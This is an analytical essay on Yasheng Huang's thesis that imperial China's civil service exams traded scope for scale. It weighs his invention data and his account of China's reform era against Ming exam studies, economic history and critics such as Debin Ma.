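# Yasheng Huang on scale and scope in China's technological history

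## What Huang means by scale and scope, and how the imperial exams produced scale

Yasheng Huang is an economist at the MIT Sloan School of Management who studies China's economy and political history. In his 2023 book, *The Rise and Fall of the EAST*, and in related talks and book projects, he argues that a country needs both scale and scope. Scale is his term for uniformity and the power to organise that comes with it, and scope is his term for diversity and competition among ideas. He says imperial China gained scale by suppressing scope. He uses this argument to explain why China did not have the first industrial revolution despite its long early lead in technology, and to explain its growth after 1978 and judge its prospects now.

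EAST stands for exams, autocracy, stability and technology, with technology also covering economic growth. Huang puts the exams first because he thinks they explain the other three. They are the keju, the civil service examinations that China's emperors used to recruit officials. Huang dates them from 587. Zhang and Zheng (2023), in *Intergenerational mobility through inhabited meritocracy*, start at 605 but admit that the date is unclear. The Qing court abolished the exams in 1905. In *The Rise and Fall of the EAST*, a China Project interview named after the book, Huang told the podcast host Kaiser Kuo that he was looking for a specific way of training people that shaped how they approached the world and the state. He wanted a mechanism of this kind rather than the Confucian values to which many writers trace modern China.

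Huang illustrates scale with a factory that makes a million identical nails or engines. He also applies the word to government, where it covers industrial policy, the apparatus a state uses to organise science and the economy, and the money it commits, such as China's research spending, which is second only to that of the United States. Scope means differences in opinion, ethnicity, ideology or values. A society with too much scale succeeds in some ways and fails in others. Imperial China, for example, held together but could not develop its economy. In a society with too much scope, people cannot act together. Huang's example is the United States, where people cannot agree on climate change, gun control or masks in a pandemic. He also blames its poor basic health care and schooling on a lack of scale. He thinks India has too much scope and today's China too much scale. The two tend to work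 against each other, so a country has to trade some of one for the other, and Huang calls finding the right balance "a bit of a guesswork".

### The keju, step by step

Chinese rulers examined would-be officials long before the keju. Under the Han dynasty, an official recommended a man, who then had something close to an oral interview. These interviews were held irregularly and without much of a curriculum. Huang credits Wendi, the founder of the Sui dynasty, with turning this practice into a system that men could enter without a patron. Wu Zetian, the only woman to rule China as emperor, brought in candidates from lower social ranks and examined some of them herself, though women could never sit the exams. Zhu Yuanzhang, who founded the Ming dynasty in the fourteenth century, funded about 2,300 free preparatory schools in a country with some 2,400 administrative units.

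By the Ming, the curriculum was fixed. All questions came from the Confucian canon, the Four Books and Five Classics, as the twelfth-century philosopher Zhu Xi had interpreted it. Zhang and Zheng note that candidates earned no points for their own opinions outside it. The texts ran to some 400,000 characters. Huang suspects that the canon was chosen partly for its length, because a doctrine that takes years to memorise sets a high bar, whereas almost anyone could learn the Ten Commandments. Buddhism and Daoism were too ambiguous for a standardised test, which needs straightforward answers. He calls this a conjecture. If he is right, the exam both selected able people and ensured that they had all absorbed the same ideas.

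Open entry and anonymous marking kept patronage out of the exams. In the Ming metropolitan exam, each candidate had a number instead of a name, soldiers patrolled the doorless cells, and 200 to 300 copyists rewrote every essay so that no examiner could recognise a candidate's handwriting. There is decent evidence that such measures mattered. In *Elite Capture, Meritocracy and Social Stability*, Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) studied Northern Song (960–1127) reforms that made scripts anonymous and ended local officials' power to recommend candidates. They compared prefectures with and without prominent families, before and after the reforms. The share of successful candidates from commoner backgrounds rose and social unrest fell where such families had been able to capture the exams.

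The same study complicates Huang's chronology, since it finds officials still recommending candidates more than three centuries after the Sui. Huang concedes that recommendation survived and says the Sui only shifted the balance toward exams. On that account, the system he describes took nearly eight hundred years to develop, from Wendi's exams to the Ming schools, so one should be careful about crediting all of it to the sixth century.

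The Ming exams had three levels. The provincial exams passed a set quota of candidates. The metropolitan exam in Beijing then passed roughly 300 men each time, who went on to the palace exam, where they spent a day answering a question from the emperor. Everyone passed this last exam, but the emperor and his senior officials ranked the men, knowing who they were, and a high rank usually meant a more promising first post.

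All this effort led to one career, government office. Historians often say the keju created social mobility, but Huang, in ChinaTalk's *Autocracy and Stagnation*, prefers the term "political mobility". A farmer's son could become an official, but the exam did not lead to commerce, a university, a church or an opposition party. Wealthy families also sought office. Kuo gave the example of a salt merchant who spends his profits on educating his son for it, and Huang agreed that this was the lure of the system. Huang (2023) argues in *The Exam that Broke Society* that the keju funnelled the country's best talent into state service at the expense of intellectual autonomy. Those who failed seldom blamed the exam, and many attributed the result to fate, according to the historian Benjamin Elman, quoted in Palladium's *When Elite Persistence Improves Society* (2022). The same article reports that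 after the exams were abolished in 1905, regions with larger exam quotas founded more firms. This would be expected if the exams had been keeping capable people out of business, though those regions may also have had more schooling to begin with.

China had merchants, monks and scholars, but in Huang's view it had no organised body of them with its own money and leaders, like the guilds, churches and universities of Europe. He illustrates the difference with two near contemporaries. Henry VIII needed the Pope's permission to leave his wife, while the Wanli emperor could act without anyone's permission and met resistance only from his own officials and only over his choice of heir.

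Huang and Yang (2022), in *A Longevity Mechanism of Chinese Absolutism*, argue that the imperial exams made China's autocracy last. The exams cannot have started it, since Huang and his co-author, Clair Yang of the University of Washington, date the imperial system to 221 BCE, eight centuries before the keju. Between the seventh and tenth centuries, Chinese rulers came to reign longer and lose their thrones less often, mainly because elites fought less among themselves. Wang and Yang (2025), in *The Political Economy of China's Imperial Examination System*, have since looked for the link between exams and political stability across 112 historical polities. Any such link would be a correlation, however, and a state strong enough to run such an exam may have been stable for other reasons.

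Huang says that before the keju, emperors executed ministers who crossed them, and that afterward such ministers typically resigned. *Noble No More* (Chen, Fan and Huang 2023, where Huang is Zhichen Huang) follows the careers of 5,353 officials between 265 and 1644 and finds that elites of the exam era were more exposed to purges outside the law and died younger. The paper attributes this to the keju removing the nobility, which had been the last check on the emperor. These findings support Yasheng Huang's link from exams to autocracy but contradict his claim that emperors then treated their ministers more gently.

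### What the exam records show about family background

If the keju picked men on ability, a candidate's family should not have affected his results. Huang and Yang tested this on 12,752 Ming candidates. They measured political connections by the father's official position. Lacking records of land or income, they measured wealth by the candidate's number of wives. They report that family background had no significant effect at the first two levels, but that wealthier candidates did worse at the palace exam. They think the emperor deliberately marked rich men down, because a minister with his own land and money could become a threat. Kuo's rival theory is that men with several wives had less time to study.

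Zhang and Zheng ran a similar analysis and published coefficients. They turned each man's rank into a score from 0 to 100 and held age, province and other traits constant.

| Effect on exam score (standard error) | Metropolitan exam, anonymous | Palace exam, names known |
|---|---|---|
| One more wife or concubine | −0.43 (0.60), not significant | −1.54 (0.60), significant |
| Father one step higher on a 20-step scale of office | +0.09 (0.06), not significant | +0.49 (0.06), significant |

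The wealth penalty is small. In a class of 300, an extra wife lowered a candidate's rank by four or five places. The two wealth estimates differ by only about 1.1 points, and each has a standard error of 0.6, so they do not clearly show that the palace treated rich men worse than the anonymous examiners did. The evidence that connections mattered is much stronger. Men whose families had held high office for generations scored 8.5 points better at the palace exam than men without influential forebears, a difference of about 25 places in 300. *Favoritism in Meritocracy*, another study of the Ming exams, found that candidates from the home region of a grand secretary, one of the emperor's chief advisers, also did better at the palace, while the advisers had little influence on the metropolitan round. Anonymity therefore seems to have worked, and once it ended, connections helped candidates more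 than wealth hurt them. These results fit less neatly with the idea that the emperor levelled everyone beneath him, but they can still fit Huang's theory, since official families owed their standing to the throne and landed families did not.

A larger problem is that Zhang and Zheng almost certainly studied the same men as Huang and Yang, so the two papers are not independent tests. Zhang and Zheng started with 14,116 men in Harvard's China Biographical Database and dropped 1,364 with missing ages or ranks, which leaves 12,752, exactly Huang and Yang's figure. Every man in that database had also passed the exams. The "no effect" result therefore means that, among those who passed, coming from a rich or well-connected family did not lead to a higher rank. It cannot show how many poor boys never sat the exams. The records offer only mixed, indirect evidence on that question. Of the men in the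 sample, 71 per cent came from families with no influence in the bureaucracy over three generations, but households registered as official were heavily over-represented. Men with money could also buy posts, and 20 to 40 per cent of officials did so even when the exams were at their peak, according to figures from the historian Ping-ti Ho that Huang and Yang cite.

Huang also told ChinaTalk that the finding went back to the sixth and seventh centuries. The evidence does not cover that period, because the candidates were from the Ming dynasty and the kind of anonymous marking he praises began under the Song.

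Huang still thinks the system had a benefit, which was to produce a large population with similar basic skills. Boys began preparing at three or four, and since mothers did most of the teaching, they had to be able to read too. Huang thinks this helped East Asian countries with a keju tradition when they industrialised, because mass-producing shirts, electric cars or solar panels requires workers with similar training. He does not claim it was the only factor. The same uniformity also had a drawback, because officials who had all memorised one doctrine were consistent administrators but poor critics. Huang connects this with the fall in Chinese invention after the sixth century.

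### Can anyone measure the balance?

Huang uses "scale" to cover at least size, sameness and state support, and a country can have more of one without having more of the others. The United States spends more on research than China does, so by one of his measures it has more scale than any other country. Yet he lists it among the countries that lack scale, because there he means agreement rather than spending. Sameness can even reduce size, since enforcing one set of ideas can leave fewer people educated. *The Literary Inquisition*, a study of imperial China's persecution of scholar-officials, found that fewer men sat the exams where the state persecuted them, and that literacy in the early twentieth century was 2.25 to 4 percentage points lower as a result.

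Scope has a similar problem. Huang borrows a contrast from business history between two kinds of economy. In the Soviet Union each republic specialised, so that one might make all the widgets and the others none, and he calls this scale. In China after 1978 regional units duplicated one another and competed, and he calls this scope. But if scale means homogeneity and scope means heterogeneity, the labels are the wrong way round, because the Soviet republics were the ones that differed. China had competition, which the Soviet Union lacked. Perhaps scope should simply mean competition, since that is a narrower idea and easier to observe.

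A worse problem with "balance" is that it can make Huang's explanation circular. He says imperial China could not develop its economy because it had too little scope, but this is circular if the main evidence for too little scope is that the economy failed to develop. To avoid this, a historian would have to score a society's scope before knowing how the society turned out. Huang's remarks on organised society suggest possible measures, such as the number of bodies outside the state that raise their own funds and choose their own leaders, or the share of the best-educated people who go into government service. A historian could score China this way century by century, without looking at inventions, and then check whether invention fell when the score for scope was low.

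Even that would only show whether more scope is better than less. Finding a balance also requires cases where extra scope did harm, scored in advance in the same way. Huang's examples of such harm are India and American arguments about masks. His placements imply a forecast that more uniformity should help India and hurt China, but without a figure for where either country now stands, almost any outcome could be made to fit it.

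## The Needham question: when and why Chinese invention declined

Joseph Needham was a Cambridge biochemist who became a historian of Chinese science. In 1954 he published the first volume of *Science and Civilisation in China*, a series that he, his students and his colleagues extended to 27 volumes. In his 1948 proposal for the series, quoted in The New Atlantis' *In Search of Chinese Science*, he posed his famous question of what had prevented "the rise of modern science in Asia". In a later, more precise version, quoted in Inference, he defined modern science as putting hypotheses about nature into mathematical form and asked why this took off only in the West, in Galileo's time.

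Huang asks why China led the world in technology and then failed to industrialise. In *Reframing the Needham Question*, Huang (2024) credits this version of the question to Needham too, though it concerns machines and output rather than mathematics. In *How China Uses Social Homogeneity to Build Autocracy*, a review of *The Rise and Fall of the EAST*, Yousuf and Garodia pick out the book's narrower question of why China was inventive in some periods and not in others.

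A count of Chinese inventions can help with the narrower question, but it cannot settle either of the larger ones. China did not industrialise when it was at its most inventive, so a later decline in invention cannot fully explain why it never did. A country can also invent less than it used to and still be ahead of its rivals. Most of the world had no industrial revolution of its own, which suggests that historians need to explain England's case rather than China's. They would need a comparable count of European inventions to do so. Inventions such as ploughs and pumps are also poor evidence about mathematical physics, the subject of Needham's own question.

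### The invention database

Huang thought the existing answers were mostly untested generalisations about Chinese culture. He told Kuo that even Needham's graph of China's progress was "a mental graph rather than an empirical graph". So Huang and his Chinese collaborators built the Chinese Historical Invention Dataset. The national science foundations of both countries turned them down, and Huang raised private money instead. About 40 research assistants then spent six years digitising the material. According to a Jesus College, Cambridge, summary of a talk by Huang, the database has 10,350 entries and runs from the fifth century BCE to the nineteenth century CE. The entries come from Needham's volumes and a history of science and technology by the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Each entry has the same weight, so gunpowder counts the same as a minor tool.

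Descriptions of the project disagree about when its data start. Huang told Kuo in 2023 that they start in the fifth century BCE, and *Reframing the Needham Question* (2025), the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science's announcement of another of his talks, gives the same date. The notice for his 2024 talk gives the fourth century. He probably has not changed the start date, since the fifth century appears both before and after that notice. The fourth-century date may come from his division of Chinese history into eras, the most inventive of which begins in that century. The difference hardly matters for the decline, which he dates about a thousand years later.

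The 2025 announcement also mentions two datasets instead of one. These may be the two original sources, kept separate, or one may be new. A decline that appeared separately in two independent lists would be much stronger evidence than a decline in one merged list, but the announcement gives only a joint result.

Huang measures inventiveness by dividing the number of inventions in a period by the population, using Chinese historians' estimates for each dynasty. This rate can fall even when the number of inventions rises. For example, if a hypothetical dynasty of 50 million people produced 100 inventions and a later one of 100 million produced 150, the number of inventions would rise by half, but inventiveness would fall by a quarter, from 2 inventions per million people to 1.5.

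Huang and four co-authors have been preparing a full account for Princeton University Press. The Sloan Foundation (2024) gave $50,000 toward it under the title *The Needham Question: The Rise and Fall of Chinese Technology in History*. In September 2025 the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science still described it as an ongoing project. Huang's claims about the data therefore appear mostly in the 2023 book, interviews and talks. He has been fairly careful about them and wrote in 2024 that the findings, "if valid", may revise some settled views.

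### An early peak and a long decline

*Lessons of History*, from the Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, summarizes the main results Huang presented in a 2023 lecture. China was most inventive from the fourth century BCE to the sixth century CE. Invention per head then declined from the sixth century to the thirteenth, and again from the thirteenth to the twentieth. Inventiveness peaked during what Huang calls China's "European moment", the Han–Sui interregnum of about 220 to 580, when rival kingdoms divided China.

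Historians usually date the decline of Chinese technology to the sixteenth or seventeenth century, about a thousand years later than Huang does. Huang says Needham based his late date on when Western science rose rather than on when Chinese science fell. If so, the two dates are compatible, because China could have begun to slow down in the sixth century and still led Europe until the sixteenth.

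Huang has a second measure that points to the same period. A group of scientists used digitised texts to count how often later writers referred to works from each era, and the count was highest for the interregnum. This is some support from outside the invention data, although the measure would need to allow for older works having had longer to attract references.

Huang attributes the decline to the loss of competition. During the interregnum, kingdoms competed, people moved between them, and Confucianism had strong rivals in Buddhism and Daoism. The Sui then reunified the country and introduced the keju, which raised Confucianism above the other schools and, in Huang's view, drew talent into a single career. He also finds that China was more inventive when Buddhism was more widespread, which he takes as a sign that diversity of ideas helps invention. Once that diversity was gone, invention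 declined despite state support, which Huang measured by the share of inventors on the government payroll and describes as substantial.

The retreat of Buddhism, however, cannot have started the decline. Wu Zetian, who ruled in the late seventh century, was a Buddhist, and Huang places Buddhism's decline under the Song, about four hundred years after the turning point he identifies. Buddhism's retreat fits better as a reason the decline continued. The Mongols, who conquered the Song, made Zhu Xi's narrow form of Confucianism the basis of the exams. Huang calls the result the most restrictive institution in Chinese history, and it began at about the same time as the second decline he identifies.

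Political unity and the exams are also hard to separate, because the Sui brought in both. The periods when China had one without the other are the most informative:

| Period | Politics | Exams and ideas | Invention per head, according to Huang |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warring States, to 221 BCE | Divided | No keju, many rival schools | High |
| Qin and Han, 221 BCE to 220 CE | Mostly united | Irregular interviews, no keju | High |
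| Han–Sui interregnum, about 220 to 580 | Divided | No keju, many rival schools | Highest |
| Tang, 618 to 907 | United for most of the period | Early keju | Declining |
| Five Dynasties, 907 to 960 | Divided | Keju, with less open debate | No revival |
| Song to Qing, 960 to 1912 | Mostly united | Keju, with a narrowing curriculum | Declining |

China was a single empire for more than four of the ten centuries in Huang's peak era, so unity alone did not end invention. Invention did not revive during the Five Dynasties, when China was divided again, so division was not enough to bring it back. Both comparisons support Huang's emphasis on the exams and on ideas. But the Five Dynasties lasted only 53 years, and much else changed between the Han and the Tang.

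Some critics have told Huang that he started from a Western belief in freedom and found what he wanted. He replies that he knew the interregnum only from reading the historical novel *Romance of the Three Kingdoms* as a schoolboy, and that the peak came from the data. This is a good answer to the charge of bias, but if Huang saw the peak first and built his theory to explain it, the peak cannot also test the theory. A proper test would need data he had not already seen, such as invention rates by region.

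### War, the Song and Needham's choices

Kuo objected that China's most inventive periods were also its most violent, so war might have driven invention. Huang accepts the correlation. He first replies that the Five Dynasties were also a time of war and division, yet invention did not surge, though he admits this is the weaker part of his defence because the period was short. He mainly argues that war creates demand for new weapons but does not supply the people who can invent them. The United States wanted an atomic bomb, but it also needed government money, scientists whom Hitler had driven out, and physicists free to argue with one another.

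The argument shows that war is not enough, but war could still have been a large part of the cause. Huang told Kuo that he and his co-authors planned a better test, which would separate military from civilian inventions. If the interregnum was just as inventive in civilian fields, demand for weapons cannot be the full explanation. This test would not solve a problem with the population figures. Wars kill people and drive others off the tax registers, which raises the number of inventions per head even if the number of inventions stays the same. In the hypothetical example, if the first dynasty's population fell from 50 million to 40 million, its 100 inventions would rise from 2 per million people to 2.5. Something similar happened to incomes in the seventeenth century. Broadberry and Zhai (2025), in *Innovation and the Great Divergence*, find that output per head in the Yangzi Delta, China's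 richest region, rose sharply as the Ming gave way to the Qing, because so many people had died.

Ilari Mäkelä, who co-hosted Huang's interview with ChinaTalk, raised the Song dynasty, which many people regard as China's most inventive period. Huang credits the Song with gunpowder, printing and the compass, three of the "four great inventions", and concedes that this challenges his thesis. He and his co-authors have therefore devised a measure of each invention's importance. He says the interregnum still ranks first when major inventions are given more weight, partly because of its advances in pure mathematics and partly because of important but lesser-known inventions. He thinks the Song's busy commerce probably helped technology, but only up to a point, because merchants worked under political restrictions.

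The weighting addresses the complaint that the database treats all inventions alike, provided the weights are sound. If importance means later influence, for example, the weights favor older inventions. The result also establishes only which period ranked highest. The Song may still have been more inventive than the Tang, and if so, inventiveness did not decline continuously over the seven centuries after the Sui.

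Economic evidence makes the Song harder to fit into a story of decline. Broadberry and Zhai estimate that total factor productivity grew under the Northern Song, when China was the richest country in the world, and mostly fell under the Ming and Qing. Growth in total factor productivity is the part of output growth that extra labour, skills and capital cannot account for. *Two Millennia of Chinese Economic Growth* (2025) puts the peak of Chinese income per head at $1,430 in 1990 international dollars, around the year 1000, compared with $380 in 220 BCE and about $550 in the early twentieth century. Productivity is not the same as invention, and people may take centuries to make full use of a new technique. Still, China reached its economic peak some four hundred years after the start of the decline Huang describes, so a lower rate of invention did not prevent it from becoming rich by the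 standards of the time.

Another objection is that the database counts something as an invention because Needham said it was one. Huang replied to Kuo that he has "no independent capability to second-guess Needham" and that scholars have to build on the work of earlier generations. He also complains that people dismiss his data without having any of their own. That is a reasonable defence of using Needham, but Needham's aims may still have biased the data. Needham wanted to compare China with Europe and to give China credit for what it had done first. Someone looking for Chinese firsts will find most of them in the centuries before Europe caught up, whatever happened to Chinese invention afterward. The Chinese Academy of Sciences' history would be a useful check if its compilers had a different purpose, but national historians may well have looked for firsts too.

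Reviewers disagree about how far the numbers can be trusted. The political scientist Minxin Pei, in the *China Quarterly*, praised the book's "methodological virtuosity" and "robust statistical analysis". But Debin Ma, an economic historian at Oxford, described the database in the Taipei Times (2024) as "an amalgam of disparate inventions, varying definitions and indeterminate categories". Ma's criticism seems to matter more than Pei's praise for this part of the book. If a compiler counts an improved loom as a new invention in one century and as a refinement of an old one in another, the measured rate of invention will change even if the actual rate did not.

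Lost records, on the other hand, may strengthen Huang's case. Morgan's *Discerning Patterns in Medieval Chinese Polymathy Through Bibliometrics* draws on thousands of lost works to study medieval Chinese astronomers and mathematicians. If early texts have disappeared more often than later ones, the database misses more early inventions than late ones, and the true early peak was higher than the one Huang found. The bias could also run the other way, because Chinese writers sometimes credited ancient figures with later inventions. Huang could check this by counting only inventions supported by an object or text from the time.

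### Is a rate per head the right measure?

People can share an invention without reducing what each of them gets from it. A hundred million people can use a method of printing books as easily as fifty million can. In the hypothetical example, the larger dynasty adds 150 new techniques that everyone can use, and the smaller one adds only 100. The rate per head is a sensible measure of how likely a person was to invent something, which is what Huang needs to judge whether a society encouraged creativity. But technology advances according to the total number of useful inventions, and an industrial revolution presumably depends more on that total than on the rate per head.

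The difference between total inventions and inventions per person matters most for the later centuries. China had about 160 million people by 1600, according to figures Broadberry and Zhai cite, and its population grew further under the Qing. As the population grew, Huang's per-person measure would show a decline even if the number of inventions held steady. His case would be much stronger if the total also fell.

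### Were the exams too small at first?

Huang dates the start of the decline to the century when the keju exams began, but they were then at their weakest, long before anonymous marking and the Ming schools. Ma notes that only a tiny percentage of men ever got through the system. It is hard to see how an exam that few people sat could have made China less inventive within a generation or two.

Huang told Kuo that invention declined "gradually over a period of a few hundred years", as one would expect if the exams spread slowly. An exam can also influence many more people than it passes, because boys who fail have spent their youth on the same books. This argument fits the Ming well, when there were schools to prepare them, but fits the sixth and seventh centuries much less well. The exams are therefore a more convincing cause of the later decline than of the first, although Huang gave them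 an important role in the first in his 2025 talk. He could test whether the exams caused the decline by comparing regions. If they did, invention should have fallen earliest and furthest where the most men studied for them.

One of Ma's corrections helps Huang's argument. Huang argues that the keju exam system decayed under the Qing, partly because the government sold official titles. Ma replies that the sale of titles was strictly regulated until the mid-nineteenth-century Taiping Rebellion, and that historians have shown the Qing exams to be a highly refined tool of indoctrination. If the exams suppressed invention, their decay should have allowed some recovery, so the continued decline is easier to explain if the exams were working better than ever.

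The Tang dynasty does not fit easily with the idea of balance. China Books Review's *Yasheng Huang on Autocracy vs. Creativity* (2023), which introduces a talk by Huang, lists the Tang among China's most prosperous periods, when bureaucratic control coexisted with diverse ideas. Kuo called it a nice balance between scale and scope, and Huang did not object. Yet the whole dynasty falls within the first decline in invention. One possible explanation is that the Tang could have been rich and open, with plenty of earlier inventions to draw on, while producing fewer new ones per head.

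That solution creates a problem for Huang's larger argument. By his figures, China was most inventive during centuries of division, when it had the most scope and the least scale. Kuo thought those centuries may have had too much scope. The database therefore supports the claim that scope helps invention, but it gives no sign of a point beyond which more scope does harm. To show that such a point exists, Huang has to turn to other outcomes, such as stability, and he accepts that the inventive periods were less stable. The right balance then depends on how much stability a country is willing to give up for invention.

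### Rival answers to the question

The economist Justin Yifu Lin also blames the exams, but for a later failure. In *The Needham Puzzle* (1995), he argued that before modern science, new techniques came mostly from farmers and craftsmen who discovered them by chance while working, so China's large population was an advantage. Population size mattered less once Europeans began to invent through systematic experiment, and China's most able men were studying the classics instead of mathematics because the exams rewarded it. Lin's theory does not require invention to have declined in the sixth century. In his theory, the total number of people trying things also matters more than the rate of invention per head.

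Broadberry and Zhai's account emphasizes productivity, trade and land instead. In the eleventh century, income per head in Britain was less than half that of the region around Kaifeng, the Song capital. The Yangzi Delta stayed ahead of Britain until the end of the seventeenth century, then fell behind as its population grew faster than its farmland. Meanwhile, northwestern Europe had moved workers out of farming and opened new trade routes to Asia and the Americas. These were innovations in a broad sense, but many would not appear in a list of inventions. If the two regions diverged only around 1700, a decline in invention that began in the sixth century is at most a distant cause, and Huang would have to explain why its economic effects took eleven hundred years to appear.

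Many historians of science think the Needham question is a mistake. Benjamin Elman and Nathan Sivin, whose work *Inference* mentions, have argued that Chinese science was not a failure even after 1600. A review of *New Perspectives on Chinese History* and two other collections suggests that scholars can abandon Needham's approach because it treats European science as the goal toward which everyone else should have been moving. The review also notes that Needham blamed China's bureaucracy and feudalism, so Huang's answer is closer to Needham's than his criticism of Needham's dates might suggest. Wang (2024), in *The Value and Prospect of the Needham Question*, sees some value in the question as well as pitfalls, and recommends combining explanations that scholars usually treat as opposites. The historians' objection applies to Huang when he asks why China had no industrial revolution, but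 much less to his narrower question, which compares China only with itself.

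## The reform era, 1978 to 2018: state support combined with freedoms found abroad

Huang thinks the years after 1978 fit his theory, even though China's economy and technology advanced quickly under a one-party state. In *China's Post-Reform Trajectory*, an interview for the Washington think tank CSIS, he said that China balanced scale and scope well between 1978 and 2018. He thinks the Communist Party kept its political scale throughout, while scope came from competition between regions, the more varied politics of the 1980s, and freedoms that Chinese people and firms used abroad.

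Huang is explaining a different kind of success here from the one he measured in imperial China. In a 2023 essay in the Taipei Times, he follows the economist William Baumol in separating invention from innovation, which means bringing an invention to market. Imperial China invented things but seldom built businesses on them, whereas entrepreneurs in the reform era turned ideas into products, jobs and tax revenue. The distinction is useful, but it means the two cases test different claims. Huang's invention database stops in the nineteenth century, and he offers no matching count for the years after 1978. The distinction also weakens his answer to the Needham question. If imperial China's trouble was that few people could commercialise an invention, a decline in inventions explains less of its failure to industrialise.

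### Competition between regions

Huang takes his account of regional competition from the economists Yingyi Qian and Chenggang Xu, who borrowed the terms "U-form" and "M-form" from the study of American companies. A U-form company has one finance department, one research department and so on, each serving the whole firm. An M-form company has several divisions, each with its own finance and product development. The divisions duplicate one another's work and sometimes compete, while headquarters concentrates on strategy.

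Qian and Xu (1993), in *Why China's economic reforms differ*, called the Soviet Union a U-form economy because its republics were specialised, and China an M-form economy because each region had a range of industries. A Chinese region could therefore experiment without stopping production elsewhere, while a Soviet republic that was the only maker of some part could not. Between 1978 and 1991, firms outside the state sector raised their share of China's industrial output from 22 to 47 per cent, without mass privatisation or a change of political system.

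By 1991, however, private firms produced only about 10 per cent of output. Township and village enterprises produced much of the rest, and many of them belonged to local governments, at least on paper. Huang (2026), in *Statism with Chinese Characteristics*, stresses that rural enterprises were really private. If local governments truly owned and ran these firms, the state, at the local level, produced part of the growth that Huang credits to entrepreneurs.

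Huang adds politics to Qian and Xu's theory. He told Kuo that the regions did well partly because Beijing kept control of them by promoting officials who delivered GDP growth. He compares this to the keju, since both gave a huge organisation one consistent standard. Beijing could not easily watch provincial leaders, but they had a reason to pursue growth anyway, because the party filled its top committee from the provinces and almost never from the ministries. Huang admits he has no documents showing that the party designed the system for this purpose. Debin Ma objects in the Taipei Times that the keju chose people for office and did not measure what they did there. Ma is right, but Huang's point about GDP does not need the comparison. If every region pursues the same target, the target is a form of scale and the race to meet it is a form of scope. Here the two supported each other, although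 Huang usually describes them as in tension.

The timing is more of a problem, because Huang told Kuo that China moved from a U-form to an M-form economy during the reforms, while Qian and Xu say it already had an M-form economy, which the reforms decentralised further. Lin, Cai and Li (1996), in *The Lessons of China's Transition to a Market Economy*, also describe a school of economists who count decentralisation among the conditions that favoured China. If the regional structure already existed under Mao, when by Huang's own account the economy did not grow very fast, it cannot have produced the later boom by itself, and something else must have let the regions make use of it.

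### The politics of the 1980s

Huang attributes this to a looser political system. In the 1980s, five different men served as party secretary, premier, president, head of the military commission and head of the Central Advisory Commission, a body of party elders that no longer exists. After 1993, in his account, only the party secretary and the premier really mattered. Division at the top gave people lower down more room to act. When the central bank refused to recognise a network of rural credit foundations, for example, the minister of agriculture gave them legitimacy. Deng Xiaoping, China's leader at the time, said the rise of township and village enterprises had surprised the party's leaders and that they could take no credit for it.

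China was still an autocracy, but Huang argues that the direction of change mattered more than the level of freedom. He told Schneider, Ottinger and Mäkelä (2024) in *Imperial Legacy* that an entrepreneur in 1978 had no Western-style property rights but, unlike in 1976, could start a business without fear of arrest. This is a plausible account of why people invested. Huang likens his reasoning to "difference-in-differences", a statistical method that compares the change in one group with the change in a similar group over the same period. But he describes only the change in China, so he cannot separate the effect of openness from the effects of other changes after Mao's death.

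Ma also points out that China's growth took off after the Tiananmen crackdown of 1989, when the political variety Huang admires had largely gone. Ma was a student in the 1980s and shares Huang's nostalgia for the mood of those years, but he remembers a poor country with a massive state sector and little recognition of private property. In the mid-1990s he found much more private business and a quietly emerging civil society. He thinks China's leaders were also responding to the success of Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Hong Kong, which an account of China alone will miss.

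Huang argues in his defence that GDP is the wrong measure. Each increment of GDP growth did more for rural incomes in the 1980s than later, and about 80 per cent of the population was rural. He grants that the leaders of the 1990s opened the economy to the world, and he now calls the net economic effect of the change "kind of a wash". The effect on rural incomes is a good reason to prefer the 1980s, but in making this argument Huang concedes that China could grow very fast without that decade's political variety, so the scope that mattered after 1989 must have come from somewhere else.

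### Borrowed scope

Huang says that much of the freedom Chinese scientists had in this period came from abroad. While researching his book, he was surprised to find that scientific exchange began before the economic opening. China sent students to the United States before the two countries restored diplomatic relations, and it signed a scientific agreement with France before it had a law on joint ventures with foreign companies. People usually describe these exchanges as training, but Huang adds that a scientist who moves from Tsinghua University in Beijing to MIT also gains MIT's academic freedom. By collaborating with such scientists, China could benefit from that freedom without granting it at home.

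MIT also has excellent laboratories, so the example cannot show whether freedom or training mattered more. The Chinese students who went to the Soviet Union in the 1950s might offer a comparison, since they received advanced training without much academic freedom. Huang also has a professional interest in the question. He co-wrote MIT's report on how the university should engage with China, according to his MIT Sloan faculty profile, *Yasheng Huang*.

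Start-ups borrowed law and finance in a similar way, mainly from Hong Kong, which was a British colony until 1997 and then kept its own legal system under Chinese sovereignty. Huang's main example is the computer maker Lenovo, which the Chinese Academy of Sciences founded in 1984. In 1988 a Hong Kong firm put HK$900,000, about US$115,000, into a joint venture with it. Lenovo moved its legal home to Hong Kong in 1993 and sold shares on the stock exchange there in 1994. Huang writes that state finance was "nowhere to be seen" in these later rounds, though he acknowledges that the academy, a state body, provided the initial funding. Lenovo is therefore a better example of mixed state and foreign support than of the state's absence.

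Other companies followed the same route. Huang cites the journalist Mara Hvistendahl, who counted nine Chinese companies among the world's 20 largest technology firms in late 2018. Six of them, including Alibaba, Baidu and ByteDance, had legal ties to Hong Kong or another overseas territory. Huang concludes that China succeeded less by building good institutions than by giving its entrepreneurs access to institutions outside the mainland. This explains why Hong Kong's courts and banks did so little for mainland start-ups under Mao, when the mainland had almost no entrepreneurs to use them.

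All these firms did well, however, so their success alone is not enough to establish that registering abroad helped. Huang would also need to know how many failed companies had registered abroad, and how similar companies fared at home. The most promising firms may have found it easiest to attract foreign investors, who then asked them to register abroad. Offshore registration also protects only part of a business. Investors can settle a dispute over shares under Hong Kong law, but the company's mainland offices, staff and customers remain subject to Chinese courts and officials.

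The economist Eswar Prasad has argued that Hong Kong no longer matters much to China, because its economy fell from a fifth of the size of China's in 1997 to a thirtieth in 2018. Huang replies that, by this reasoning, the US Constitution is useless because it has no GDP. His reply shows that relative GDP is a poor measure of Hong Kong's importance, since a small place can supply courts and capital to a large one, but it does not show how much those courts and capital were worth.

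### Huawei, 5G and the health codes

Huang also uses "scope" for partnerships between companies. Huawei, the telecoms company, worked with French, British and American firms, and a German camera maker helped with its phones. Huawei, a private company, also worked alongside government policy when it helped to build 5G, the fast mobile networks. The COVID health codes, phone apps that showed whether a person had to quarantine, combined the state's power to impose one system everywhere with technology from Tencent and Alibaba. Huang thinks the codes worked well early in the pandemic because they made quarantine more targeted. He told Kuo that in China "the scale only succeeded in areas where you also had the scope".

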